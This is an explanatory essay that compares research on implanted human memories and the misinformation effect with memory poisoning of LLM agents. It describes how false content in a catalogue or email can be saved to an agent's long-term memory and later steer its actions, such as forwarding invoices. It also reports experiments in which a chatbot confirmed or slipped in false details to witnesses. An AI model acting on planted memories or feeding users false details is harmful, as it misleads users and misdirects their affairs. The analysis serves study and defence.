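# What Research on Implanted Human Memories Shows About Poisoning Agent Memory

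## How people and AI agents remember, and what it means to plant a false memory

The misinformation effect occurs when people report an event less accurately after encountering false information about it. Psychologists have studied it for about fifty years, largely because courts depend on witnesses. Security researchers have more recently begun studying a problem that looks similar in AI agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps for a user. Many agents now save notes in one session and read them in later ones, so someone who inserts a false note may be able to steer what an agent does weeks later. Whether the psychology helps with the security problem depends on how similarly the two kinds of memory work.

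### Encoding, storage and retrieval in people

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. Encoding turns what a person perceives into something the brain can keep, storage holds it over time, and retrieval brings it back into awareness. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* reports a representative survey of the US population in which 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera. All 16 experts who judged the same statement disagreed.

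A person's memory of an event begins to differ from the event at encoding. People attend to part of a scene and miss the rest, and what they store includes their interpretation of what they saw. *Myths of trauma memory* reports that exact details then fade while the gist lasts. At retrieval, people fill in the surviving fragments with general knowledge, usually without noticing. *State-Dependent Memory* traces the idea that retrieval is as constructive as encoding to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Psychologists call remembering reconstructive because the person builds a plausible account from partial material each time.

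Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale whose plot seemed disjointed to them, and asked them to retell it after various delays. Their versions lost detail and drifted towards what made sense to the teller. *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection* (Denis, DiPietro and colleagues, 2024) used the same tale with 114 Harvard undergraduates. The students heard it twice and recalled it 12 hours later, after either a day awake or a night's sleep. About half had also practised recalling it shortly after listening. The researchers split the story into 42 statements and classified every error. The errors included giving guns to warriors who fight with bows and arrows and turning a seal hunt into a fishing trip.

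Students who had either slept or practised recalled more of the story correctly than students who had done neither. They also added more inferences, which are details the story implies but never states. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about thirty students and everyone heard the same odd story. Still, the same conditions increased both correct recall and inferences, which suggests that it may be hard to remove distortion without affecting the rest of memory. *Defending the narrative self* goes further and presents many such errors as by-products of something useful, since a memory that a person has updated and interpreted may serve present needs better than an exact copy.

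### Event, misleading information, test

If people rebuild an event each time they recall it, a detail learned later can end up in the rebuilt version. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that Elizabeth Loftus helped to found in the early 1970s, describes the standard three-phase experiment on this. Participants first see an event, such as a film of a road accident. They then encounter misleading information about it, perhaps in a question, another witness's account or a news report. Finally, they take a memory test on the original event. A comparison group follows the same steps without the false detail, and the difference in accuracy between the two groups is the misinformation effect. In one familiar version, people who had seen a stop sign later remembered a yield sign.

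The experimenter knows what really happened and chooses the false detail, so a difference between the groups can be traced to the second phase. But the researcher sees only what participants report, not the stored memory itself. A wrong answer could mean that the original memory is lost, that it survives but the participant recalls the newer detail instead, or that the participant misjudged where a remembered detail came from, which is a failure of source monitoring.

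### An agent's memory, step by step

In an invented, harmless example, a café owner asks an agent to summarise a wholesale catalogue. The catalogue contains the statement that the user prefers to buy coffee from a firm called Northgate, though the owner has never expressed this preference.

The catalogue first enters the context window, the text that a model can work on at one time. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the owner's request and whatever the tools return, all in one sequence. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats the window as the agent's short-term memory because it ends with the session. Every session in Claude Code, a coding agent, begins with a fresh window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. A larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents still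 do not carry over to the next one by themselves (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). If nothing else happens, the Northgate line disappears when the owner closes the session.

To last, the line has to become a note. Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- The input contains an explicit instruction to save something, and the agent carries it out.
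- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model judges what fits.
- The system compresses the history into a summary when the window fills up or the session ends, a step known as compaction.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

The Northgate line contains no instruction to save anything, but it could still be saved under a standing policy or during compaction. A policy of saving useful information would cover a supplier preference. Which program writes to memory also matters. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants whose own model calls a memory tool from those with an external memory manager, such as the open-source system Mem0. An external manager processes the conversation separately and extracts what to keep, so the model that answered the café owner doesn't choose what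 is saved.

The next step in many systems is consolidation, in which a model rewrites conversations or documents into shorter stored notes. Psychologists use the same word for the strengthening and reshaping of human memories over time, including during sleep, but the shared name isn't evidence of a shared process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a version of this step in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, wrote single notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. A background process, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 and expanded in 2026, now draws on many chats at once and revises what it has stored. For example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past trip once the date has passed. In the café example, the same sort of step might merge several notes into one line saying that the user runs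 a café, opens at seven and buys coffee from Northgate. That line no longer mentions the catalogue, so it reads like something the owner said.

Agents can store memories as a plain text file, a database of extracted facts or a network of linked records. A stored note does not fade unless the system has a rule for expiring or merging old entries. It can also outlast its source. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. Similarly, the café owner would still have the note after throwing away the catalogue.

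Retrieval works in one of two main ways. In a similarity search, a model converts each note and each new request into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings lie close together. For a note n and a request q, the usual score is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(n, q) = (n · q) / (|n| |q|)

The system returns the notes with the highest scores. A request to reorder coffee beans would probably bring up the Northgate note, and a request to redo the staff rota probably would not. Other agents load a file at the start of a session instead of searching. Claude Code reads in the first 200 lines or 25KB of its own notes, so a supplier note near the top would be present in every session, even one about the rota. Dash and colleagues compared HERMES, which copies its memory into the system prompt when a session opens, with OpenClaw, which looks things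 up only when the model calls a search tool.

The retrieved note then sits in the context window beside the new request, and the model produces its answer or action from both. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats such notes as context and not as enforced settings, so Claude may not follow a note. A preference for Northgate may have no effect if the owner asks for the cheapest beans, but it may determine the order if the owner just asks for more beans.

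After placing the order, the agent draws on that session when it next writes to memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's life as a repeating cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing, and tracks new copies of planted content as well as the original. An order from Northgate can produce a second, true note that the café buys there, so a real purchase now supports the invented preference.

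### Memory poisoning and prompt injection

The café case is a mild example of memory poisoning, which means deliberately planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. If a model garbles an honest conversation while summarising it, the resulting false note is not poisoning, because nobody planted it. Pulipaka and colleagues give an example close to Northgate, in which a marketing page leaves an assistant with the memory that its user prefers a certain brand of drink. They assume a fairly weak attacker who cannot read or edit the memory store, takes no part in the later conversation, and controls only a document, page or file that the assistant happens to process.

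In ordinary prompt injection, text from outside contains an instruction, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Memory poisoning starts the same way, but its effect lasts longer. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misrepresents a user as wanting invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the claim as a preference may forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left the context window. In Dash and colleagues' terms, memory poisoning needs one successful write, whereas prompt injection needs its text in the active context every time.

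The two overlap, since an injected instruction is one way to get an agent to write a note. But poisoning can also work without an instruction. A plain false statement, like the Northgate line, may be enough if the agent's policy is to save statements that seem useful.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Researchers who study agents have an advantage over Loftus and her successors, because they can open the store and read it. They can see whether the false note is there, whether the system fetched it for a given task and what the agent then did. The chance that a planted note changes an action on a later task is the product of the three steps:

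P(acts) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acts on it, if retrieved)

A low result can come from any of the three factors, and each needs a different fix. In Graphiti, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues tested with a simple payload, some form of the planted text was in the store after 98% of runs. The system retrieved it in 33% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in about 8% of those tasks. In one run that the researchers inspected, the store held the text word for word, but the search returned facts that did not include it. The success rate also depends on whether tasks or runs are counted, since the attack worked at least once in 25% of runs.

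Pulipaka and colleagues had another reason for separating the stages. In their set of 200 attacks aimed at an agent's actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the planted memory only 15 times. Retrieval or use rates based on 15 cases would be mostly noise, so they tested the later stages for all models on the same set of false memories. This makes the models comparable, but the rate of use then measures only what happens once a false memory is in place. A high rate therefore overstates the risk from a model that seldom saves false memories.

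Papers also use the term "attack success rate" for different things. Dash and colleagues use it only for whether planted text is written to memory, while Yang and colleagues use it for the agent's behaviour in the session where the text first appears. The term best fits the share of trials in which the agent acts on the planted content. Figures from different papers can be compared only after checking what each one counted.

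### When a likeness counts as a real counterpart

*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) describes a computer model of human memory built partly from language models. A store representing the hippocampus keeps the gist and surprising details of each episode, and a language model representing the neocortex reconstructs the episode from them. The context window represents working memory. The model distorts stories towards more predictable versions, much as people do.

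That is good evidence that the analogy can be precise, but weaker evidence about the agents people use. In Spens and Burgess's model, consolidation retrains the language model on replayed memories, whereas in compaction as Dash and colleagues describe it, a language model writes a summary into a store. Both can lose detail and keep the gist, but by different mechanisms. Lin and colleagues are more cautious and use human memory as a source of questions, chiefly about which distinctions survive when a system recalls an experience and writes it down again.

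A human memory mechanism has a counterpart in agent memory if both act at the same stage, have the same kind of cause, and strengthen or weaken under the same changes. A similar error alone is not enough. A tired typist and a faulty photocopier can both drop a line from a page, but sleep helps only the typist. A mechanism that meets only one or two of these conditions may still suggest an experiment worth running, but it doesn't justify applying a remedy for human memory to agents.

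The witness who attributes a detail from a news report to the accident film and the agent that attributes a line from a catalogue to the café owner make errors that look alike. To pass the test, both errors would have to arise at the same stage, result from missing or weak information about origin, and become less common when that information improves. If the agent made the same mistake when the note in front of it was clearly labelled with its source, the error would have a different cause.

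People accept misinformation more readily when it comes long after the event, and Loftus and colleagues suggest that this may be because the original memory has weakened and the mismatch is harder to notice. A text file doesn't weaken over time, so if delay changes an agent's behaviour, the reason has to be something else, such as competition from newer notes. The café case also lacks the original memory that the three-phase experiment requires. The owner never chose a coffee supplier, so the catalogue had no memory to distort, and the closest human parallel may be the studies in which researchers try to implant an event that never took place.

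## Experiments in which misleading details change what witnesses report

In the classic experiments on witnesses, unlike in the café case, people did see an event before they encountered a different account of it.

### "Smashed" and "hit"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The question used the verb "hit" for nine students and "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" for the other four groups of nine. The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The real speed made much less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students put the 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph, slightly faster than their estimate for one of the two 40 mph crashes.

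A student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 miles per hour might have chosen based on the verb, with no change in memory. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, fifty were asked how fast they were going when they "hit" each other, and fifty weren't asked about speed. A week later, all of them were asked whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group with no speed question. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, "smashed" still raised the rate of yes answers by about 12 percentage points on average.

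The difference is nine or ten people, and 34 of the 50 "smashed" students correctly denied seeing glass. Nobody had mentioned glass before the test. Those who reported seeing it seem to have inferred it from a more violent crash, much as readers of "The War of the Ghosts" added details that the story only implied.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) planted a specific false detail instead. In their first experiment, 195 students watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which mentioned a sign while asking about something else. The question mentioned the sign they had seen for 95 students and the other sign for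 100. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen from each pair.

Among students whose question named the right sign, 75% chose the correct slide, compared with 41% of the misled students. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the misleading question must have led some of them to choose the wrong slide.

The gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the other group had been reminded of the correct answer. The last experiment in the series allows a fairer comparison. It used new slides and four different details, such as a pair of skis that became a shovel. Its 80 participants chose correctly 70.8% of the time when they had read nothing about a detail and 55.3% when they had read a false version.

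The students might also have remembered the right sign and picked the wrong one to please the experimenters. To test this, the researchers ran 90 more students through the procedure. They then explained its purpose and asked each student which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen wrongly, only two (12%) answered both questions correctly. The check is weak because that group was small and because a student could fail just by forgetting which sign the questionnaire had mentioned.

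Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online, using an accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. When the researchers offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points to show how confident they were, the effect shrank but did not disappear. So some of the original result probably came from people going along with what they had read.

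### Delay and weak memories

Another of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, varied when the misleading question was asked. Some students answered it right after the slides and others just before the test, which most took between 20 minutes and a week after the slides. Accuracy was 46% when the false detail came early and 31.5% when it came late. Students in the late group were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

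This fits the explanation that people can't notice a contradiction once their memory of the original detail has faded. Students who read nothing about a sign were up to 87% correct immediately after the slides, but within two days they were guessing.

But the late misinformation was also fresher at the test, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a weak memory of the slides from that of a strong memory of the question. Loftus and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. Varying the two gaps independently would have required nearly three times as many students. The researchers also noted that Dooling and Christiaansen had found the reverse in 1977, with misinformation about famous people distorting memory more when it came before the delay. Neither team could explain the disagreement.

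Experiments that weaken the original memory in other ways give the explanation some support. In their 2025 review, Loftus and colleagues describe a study in which people who were sleep-deprived while watching a crime became more prone to false memories. Losing sleep after the crime but before the misinformation did not have the same effect. In another study, people who had been drunk while watching a staged theft accepted more suggestions a week later, when sober, than people who had watched it sober. Being drunk during the misinformation can make people more resistant, presumably because they take in less of it. But a good memory in general gives little protection, since people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their past in unusual detail, accepted misinformation about as often as anyone else.

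### Repeating a claim and adding witnesses

Repetition also strengthens the effect. In everyday life, however, people who hear a claim three times have often heard it from three people. Many experiments also combined repetition with the number of sources, because each extra witness repeated the false detail. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) varied repetition and the number of sources separately in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*.

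In the first experiment, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interview transcripts. The transcripts gave each student false versions of six details, such as "City Towers" for a bank named City Central. A false detail appeared in either one transcript or all three, and numbers on the cover pages indicated that the transcripts came from either one witness or three. In the final test, students chose between the true and false versions.

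Students were right about 56% of the misleading details they had read once and 46% of those they had read three times. The number of witnesses made no clear difference, with accuracy at 49% for one and 52% for three. Because a number on a cover page is easy to overlook, the researchers repeated the experiment with 268 students and filmed interviews with different actresses. Repetition lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, and the number of witnesses again made almost no difference (58% against 57%).

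Repeating false details had no detectable effect in one comparison, where the researchers spread the unrepeated details across all three filmed interviews instead of putting them in one. Accuracy was 57% for unrepeated details and 54% for repeated ones. The researchers attributed this result to sampling error. When they pooled 19 comparisons from 12 studies, repetition increased the misinformation effect overall.

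The evidence about the number of witnesses is more limited. The pooled analysis of it used only eight comparisons, all from these experiments and one earlier study with the same design. The researchers also chose sample sizes that gave them only an even chance of detecting a small effect. Other kinds of variety may also matter. In a 1996 study by Mitchell and Zaragoza, people who encountered a false suggestion on paper, audiotape and video misremembered its source more often than people who encountered it three times in one medium.

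O'Donnell and colleagues think that repetition works by making a detail easier to retrieve, so that it feels like something the person saw, no matter who supplied it. The illusory truth effect is a close parallel in research on belief. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. If repetition does work through ease of retrieval, one source that repeats a detail can do roughly as much damage as three sources that agree on it.

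Misinformation also made confidence a poor guide to accuracy. Students who felt surer were right more often about details that the transcripts had not altered. In the first experiment, their accuracy on misleading details was close to chance at every level of confidence. In the filmed version, only the most confident answers were noticeably more accurate.

### The average effect over fifty years

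*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* is a meta-analysis, which means that it combines the results of many earlier studies statistically. Its first version covered 433 studies published between 1975 and 2022, with 51,845 participants, and put the average effect at g = 0.739. The statistic g expresses a difference between groups in units of the ordinary spread of scores:

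g = (mean accuracy without misinformation − mean accuracy with it) / standard deviation

A small correction then adjusts for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.74 means the average person in the comparison group scores higher than about 77% of the misled group. That is a substantial effect for a psychology experiment, though the two groups' scores still overlap considerably.

The 95% interval around this average ran from 0.258 to 1.220, so the true average could have been small or very large, or somewhere in between. An updated version of *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* extends the search to 2025 and includes 480 studies and 59,079 participants. The average barely changed, to 0.735, but the interval narrowed to 0.663 to 0.808. Forty-seven more studies can't account for that much narrowing, so the two versions probably calculated the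 interval differently. The narrower interval is closer to what hundreds of studies with this much variation should give.

The average effect is precise, but it is a poor guide to any single experiment. In both versions, about 92% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance differences in who took part. In the updated version, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, nearly one in five would be zero or negative, meaning that misinformation did not reduce accuracy or was even associated with better accuracy.

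The meta-analysis describes the misinformation effect as a constellation of related phenomena because participants can answer incorrectly for different reasons. One has forgotten the sign and accepts the questionnaire's description of it. Another remembers the sign but trusts the other witness more, and a third is guessing and uses whatever clue the test format provides. All three lower the accuracy score, and the mix varies between experiments.

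The misinformation effect was larger in experiments where the comparison group remembered more, which seems at odds with the research on weak memories. Part of the reason may be arithmetical, since misinformation can't reduce accuracy much in people who are already near guessing. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, reasoned that damage to a memory should be easiest to detect when the memory is neither very poor nor close to perfect. A detail has to be in memory before anything can disturb it, but someone who remembers it vividly is likely to notice that the misleading version is false.

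### What happens to the original memory

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what happens to the memory of the stop sign. Loftus originally favoured the view that the yield sign overwrites it. A rival view is that both signs stay in memory, and the newer one makes the older one harder to recall. It is also possible that many witnesses never stored the stop sign, or had already forgotten it, and accepted the suggestion because they remembered nothing that contradicted it.

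The 1978 team tested this last possibility by asking 90 students to fill in a diagram of the junction soon after they saw the slides. When the diagram included a car near the corner, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew or named it correctly. So at least half had stored the sign, but the misleading question may have filled a gap for many others. Loftus and colleagues conceded that their data could not settle whether the original memory was gone or just could not be retrieved, because nobody can prove that a lost memory will never come back.

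In 1985 McCloskey and Zaragoza argued that the standard test could not show damage to memory. Their participants saw slides of a maintenance man using a tool, such as a hammer, and later read that it was a screwdriver. The standard test asks people to choose between hammer and screwdriver. Suppose that 40 of 100 witnesses remember the hammer and the other 60 remember no tool. Without misinformation, the 60 guess and half of them are right, giving 70 correct answers in total. With misinformation, perhaps 30 of the 60 recall reading "screwdriver" and choose it. The other 30 guess and 15 are right, so the total falls to 55. Accuracy drops by 15 points even though the misinformation has not changed anyone's memory of the hammer.

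McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test replaces the screwdriver with a tool that witnesses neither saw nor read about, such as a wrench. The 60 witnesses with no memory of the hammer now have to guess, regardless of what they read, and the total number of correct answers returns to 70. Witnesses who remember the hammer but believe the text can no longer choose the screwdriver. If reading about the screwdriver had erased 20 of the 40 hammer memories, 80 people would be guessing and the total would be 60. A lower score on the modified test therefore points to memory damage, while a lower score on the standard test alone points to gap-filling or deference. The modified test can't distinguish an erased memory from an unreachable one, because both leave the witness guessing.

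In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference in accuracy between misled and control items and concluded that there was no evidence of memory impairment. However, accuracy was lower on misled items in four of the six experiments, and about three points lower on average.

Payne and colleagues later pooled 44 results from the modified test. Only 14 had been significant individually, but overall accuracy was 71.7% for misled items and 75.8% for control items. On a test with two options, witnesses who can't remember the original detail still guess correctly about half the time, so a gap of four points means that roughly eight witnesses in a hundred lost the original memory or could not retrieve it. This loss is real, but far too small to explain the drops on the standard test.

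The pooled figure has weaknesses. Researchers may have left results in the opposite direction unpublished because those results made no theoretical sense. The effect was also larger after delays of a day or more, but those studies tended to make the original details easier to learn. In one set of experiments, people who faced a long delay saw each critical slide for five seconds, while the others saw it for 0.3 seconds.

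*False memories in forensic psychology*, a review, dismisses the modified test as uninformative and reports that Zaragoza abandoned it in the 1990s. The criticism is fair if the aim is to learn why people report a suggested detail, since the test never offers that detail as an answer. It is less convincing on the narrower question the test was designed to answer, which is whether the suggestion impairs the original memory.

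Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, so that participants encountered the misleading version before the event. If a false detail is reported only because it is the more active of two memories, it should have some influence in either order, but if it overwrites or blocks an older memory, it should have no such effect when it comes first. The effect disappeared, which favours overwriting or blocking. The researchers are cautious about this, because changing the order may have affected the results in other ways.

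The evidence best fits a mixture of explanations. Misinformation fills gaps in many witnesses' memories, persuades some witnesses who remember correctly, and damages or blocks the original memory in a minority. Others may remember both versions and misjudge which one they saw. Warning witnesses after the misinformation reduces its effect on average, which would be hard to explain if the original memory were usually gone. For an agent, the corresponding question is whether a false note replaces a true one or is stored alongside it.

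### When a chatbot supplies the false detail

Recent experiments have used language models to mislead human witnesses. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in an online survey or in a chat with what the researchers called an AI police chatbot. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

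One version of the chatbot only asked the scripted questions. The other also used a language model to respond to each answer, which the researchers had instructed to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When a participant accepted the mention of a car, the chatbot confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and praised the participant's attention to detail. The table gives the average share of the five possible false memories that participants reported.

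| Condition | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead witnesses significantly more than the survey did, so the chat format does not seem to have caused the harm. The language-model chatbot misled them more than either. It differed from the scripted one by confirming false answers and repeating the false detail at greater length, and repetition alone is known to increase the effect. The experiment did not include a human interviewer, who might have done as much harm by giving the same feedback. Within a week, the gap between the language-model chatbot and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16 because the control group's errors increased.

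Participants who talked to the language-model chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. Immediately afterwards, their confidence was not significantly higher than the survey group's.

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of false content from that of conversation more cleanly. Its 180 participants read an article, then either did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. This chatbot slipped false details into the discussion, which is closer to how a malicious assistant might behave than a police interviewer that approves every answer. However, the participants were recalling a text rather than an event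 they had watched, so they had no picture of a scene to check the false details against.

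## Experiments on how people judge where a memory came from

A witness who remembers both a stop sign and a yield sign must still decide which one was in the slides. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) presents a framework that explains how people make such decisions and why they sometimes get them wrong.

### Working out a source from the memory itself

According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from its qualities as they remember it, rather than reading the source from a label attached to the memory. A memory of something seen usually contains colours and shapes, with some sense of where and when it happened. A memory of something imagined tends to have less of this detail and more traces of the person's own thinking, such as the effort of forming the image.

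Most of these judgements are quick. A hammer comes to mind with a colour and a place in the toolbox, so the person assumes they saw it. Johnson and colleagues call this heuristic judgement. Systematic judgement is slower and also uses other knowledge. People may ask whether they could have seen the toolbox from where they stood, or whether someone told them about it afterwards. An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* gives the example of a person deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

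If people judge sources this way, they should make the most mistakes when memories from two sources have similar qualities. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis on eyewitness memory, describes two earlier experiments that fit this prediction. In the first, from 1979, people saw pictures two, five or eight times and also imagined each one two, five or eight times. They then estimated how often they had seen each picture. People with vivid imaginations were worse at distinguishing the times they had seen a picture from the times they had imagined it. In the second, from 1988, people imagined words in their own voice or in another person's, and later judged which words that person had really spoken. They did better if they had imagined the words in their own voice, which was easier to tell apart from the speaker's.

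A simpler explanation for source errors is that the link between a memory and its source weakens with time. *The suggestibility effect*, a paper from the University of Bristol, compares this with the explanation that people infer the source. Errors should increase with time if the link just fades, but should depend more on how distinctive the sources are if people infer them. The paper varied the delays between event, misinformation and test in one large study, and concluded that memories for events do not simply fade away.

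The order of the event and the misinformation should also matter less if people are confusing two similar memories. In one of their two 1989 papers, Lindsay and Johnson gave people the misleading text before the picture and still found a misinformation effect. This suggests that source confusion can produce the effect without overwriting the memory of the picture. However, their result conflicts with the more recent experiment by Wiechert and colleagues, in which the effect disappeared when the misinformation came first.

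### Seen, read, both or neither?

In their other 1989 paper, Lindsay and Johnson tested whether people make fewer errors when a test directs them to think about sources. Participants looked at a photograph of four people in a cluttered office and then read a description of it. For half of them, the description mentioned eight extra objects that were not in the photograph but didn't contradict anything in it.

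The memory test listed 32 objects: eight that were only in the photograph, eight only in the misleading text, eight in both and eight in neither. Half the participants answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the photograph. The others took a source test, in which they said whether each object had been in the photograph, the text, both or neither. Misled participants who took the yes/no test often said that objects from the text had been in the photograph, but this misinformation effect disappeared on the source test.

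In Lindsay and Johnson's first experiment, people given the yes/no instructions were asked whether an object was "present in the picture". Someone who trusted the description could reasonably answer yes without remembering the object. People given the source instructions may also have learned from them that some objects appeared only in the text. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked what people remembered seeing and removed the hint about the text, and got the same result.

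*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports a similar experiment with 128 older adults, who wrote a description of the picture before and after reading the text. Misled participants made more errors than controls on the yes/no test, but not on the source test.

One interpretation is that people had the information they needed but used it only when the test required it. On a yes/no test, people may decide that familiarity is enough. When "text" is one of the possible answers, they are prompted to check what else they remember about the object, such as having read about it a few minutes earlier.

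But the source test also made people more cautious. Nuest reports that Lindsay and Johnson's source group attributed fewer objects of every kind to the picture, including objects that were in it. Lindsay and Johnson thought that stricter standards had led people to attribute to the text some things they had seen in the picture.

The same problem affects Nuest's own attempt to repeat the experiment with a delay. It began with 186 students, who saw the photograph for 20 seconds. A week later they read the text and took one of the two tests. Nuest analysed only the 99 students who had scored clearly high or clearly low on a questionnaire about the vividness of their mental images. On average, the yes/no group placed 2.10 of the eight objects that were only in the text in the picture, and the source group placed 1.16. The source group also recognised fewer of the eight objects that were only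 in the picture (2.24 against 3.48).

Nuest concluded that asking about sources had prevented the misinformation effect, but the data support this only weakly. If the source test specifically protected misled students, the gap between misled and control students should have been clearly smaller on that test than on the yes/no test, and the reduction was far from statistically significant. Among students with vivid imagery, misled students placed 1.4 more text-only objects in the picture than controls did on the yes/no test, and 0.9 more on the source test. Students with weak imagery showed hardly any gap on either test. Nuest also describes awarding points for objects marked "picture". If that left out objects marked "both", the source group's errors were undercounted.

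The week's delay may also have made the sources easier to tell apart, rather than harder as Nuest expected, because it fell between the photograph and the text. At the test, students were comparing something they had read minutes earlier with something they had seen the week before.

### Telling people that the text is wrong

The logic of opposition, a technique Larry Jacoby and colleagues developed in other memory research, separates people who believe they saw a suggested detail from people who just trust the text. The experimenter tells participants, truthfully, that any answer they remember from the text is wrong and that they should not give it. People who remember reading the detail then have a reason to leave it out, so someone who still gives it has probably mistaken it for part of the event.

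In a made-up example, 100 people see a hammer in some slides and then read that it was a screwdriver. Fifty remember reading "screwdriver", and 30 of those trust the text enough to give it as their answer. Another 20 make a source error and believe they saw a screwdriver. The remaining 30 remember neither tool and leave the question blank. On an ordinary test, 50 people answer "screwdriver". Under opposition instructions, only the 20 who made the source error do. In a real experiment some people would also guess, so researchers compare the result with how often people name a screwdriver when the text never mentioned one.

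Lindsay used these instructions in 1990 with slides of a theft. Some participants heard the misleading account soon after the slides, under similar conditions. Others heard it two days later, shortly before the test and under different conditions, which made it easier to remember where each detail had come from. Everyone learned before the test that the account contained no correct answers. Only the first group still reported seeing suggested details more often than guessing would explain. Both groups, however, remembered details from the slides less well when the account had contradicted them.

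This seems to conflict with Loftus, Miller and Burns's finding that false details do more harm when they come late. The results probably differ because participants knew different things about the source. A recent suggestion is easy to remember and to trace to its source. It can mislead people who trust the source, but people who know the source is wrong can identify the suggestion and reject it.

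Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, left only minutes between the phases. In their second experiment, 77 high-school students saw slides that included four objects they would be tested on, such as a jar of Folgers coffee. They then read a story that gave false versions of two of the objects, perhaps calling the coffee Maxwell House. The test instructions made it very clear that the story had contained misleading suggestions. For each object, students answered one question about the slides and another about the story, leaving a blank if they didn't remember.

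Students reported the story's false details 103 times. In 33 of those cases (32%), they said they had seen the detail in the slides. Guessing explains some of these errors but not most of them. Students said they had seen a false detail in the slides on 21% of questions when the story had included that detail, compared with 6% when it had not.

In 28 of the 33 cases, the student wrote the detail down for both questions. They correctly remembered reading "Maxwell House" and also believed they had seen it. Knowing one true source of a memory therefore doesn't stop people from adding a false one. A test that made students choose between "seen" and "read" would have missed many of these errors, because a student could have chosen "read" and been right.

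The warning was weaker than Lindsay's because it did not tell students that every relevant detail in the story was wrong. Some may have assumed that a detail they remembered reading was accurate. Belli and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because students had a separate place to show what they remembered from the story. The students also remembered the slides very poorly. They correctly recalled 16% of the slide details that the story had not contradicted and 10% of those it had, so they had little real memory to compare with the false one.

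People also more often believe they saw something they only read than the reverse. In the third experiment, Belli and colleagues told 288 undergraduates to write an answer twice if they remembered it from both the slides and the story. The undergraduates did this for 14% of the false details they recalled from the story, but for only 5% of the details they recalled from the slides. Belli and colleagues attribute this to people picturing a scene while reading about it, but rarely picturing written text while watching a scene. The memory of the text then has some of the visual qualities that people look for when they decide whether they saw something.

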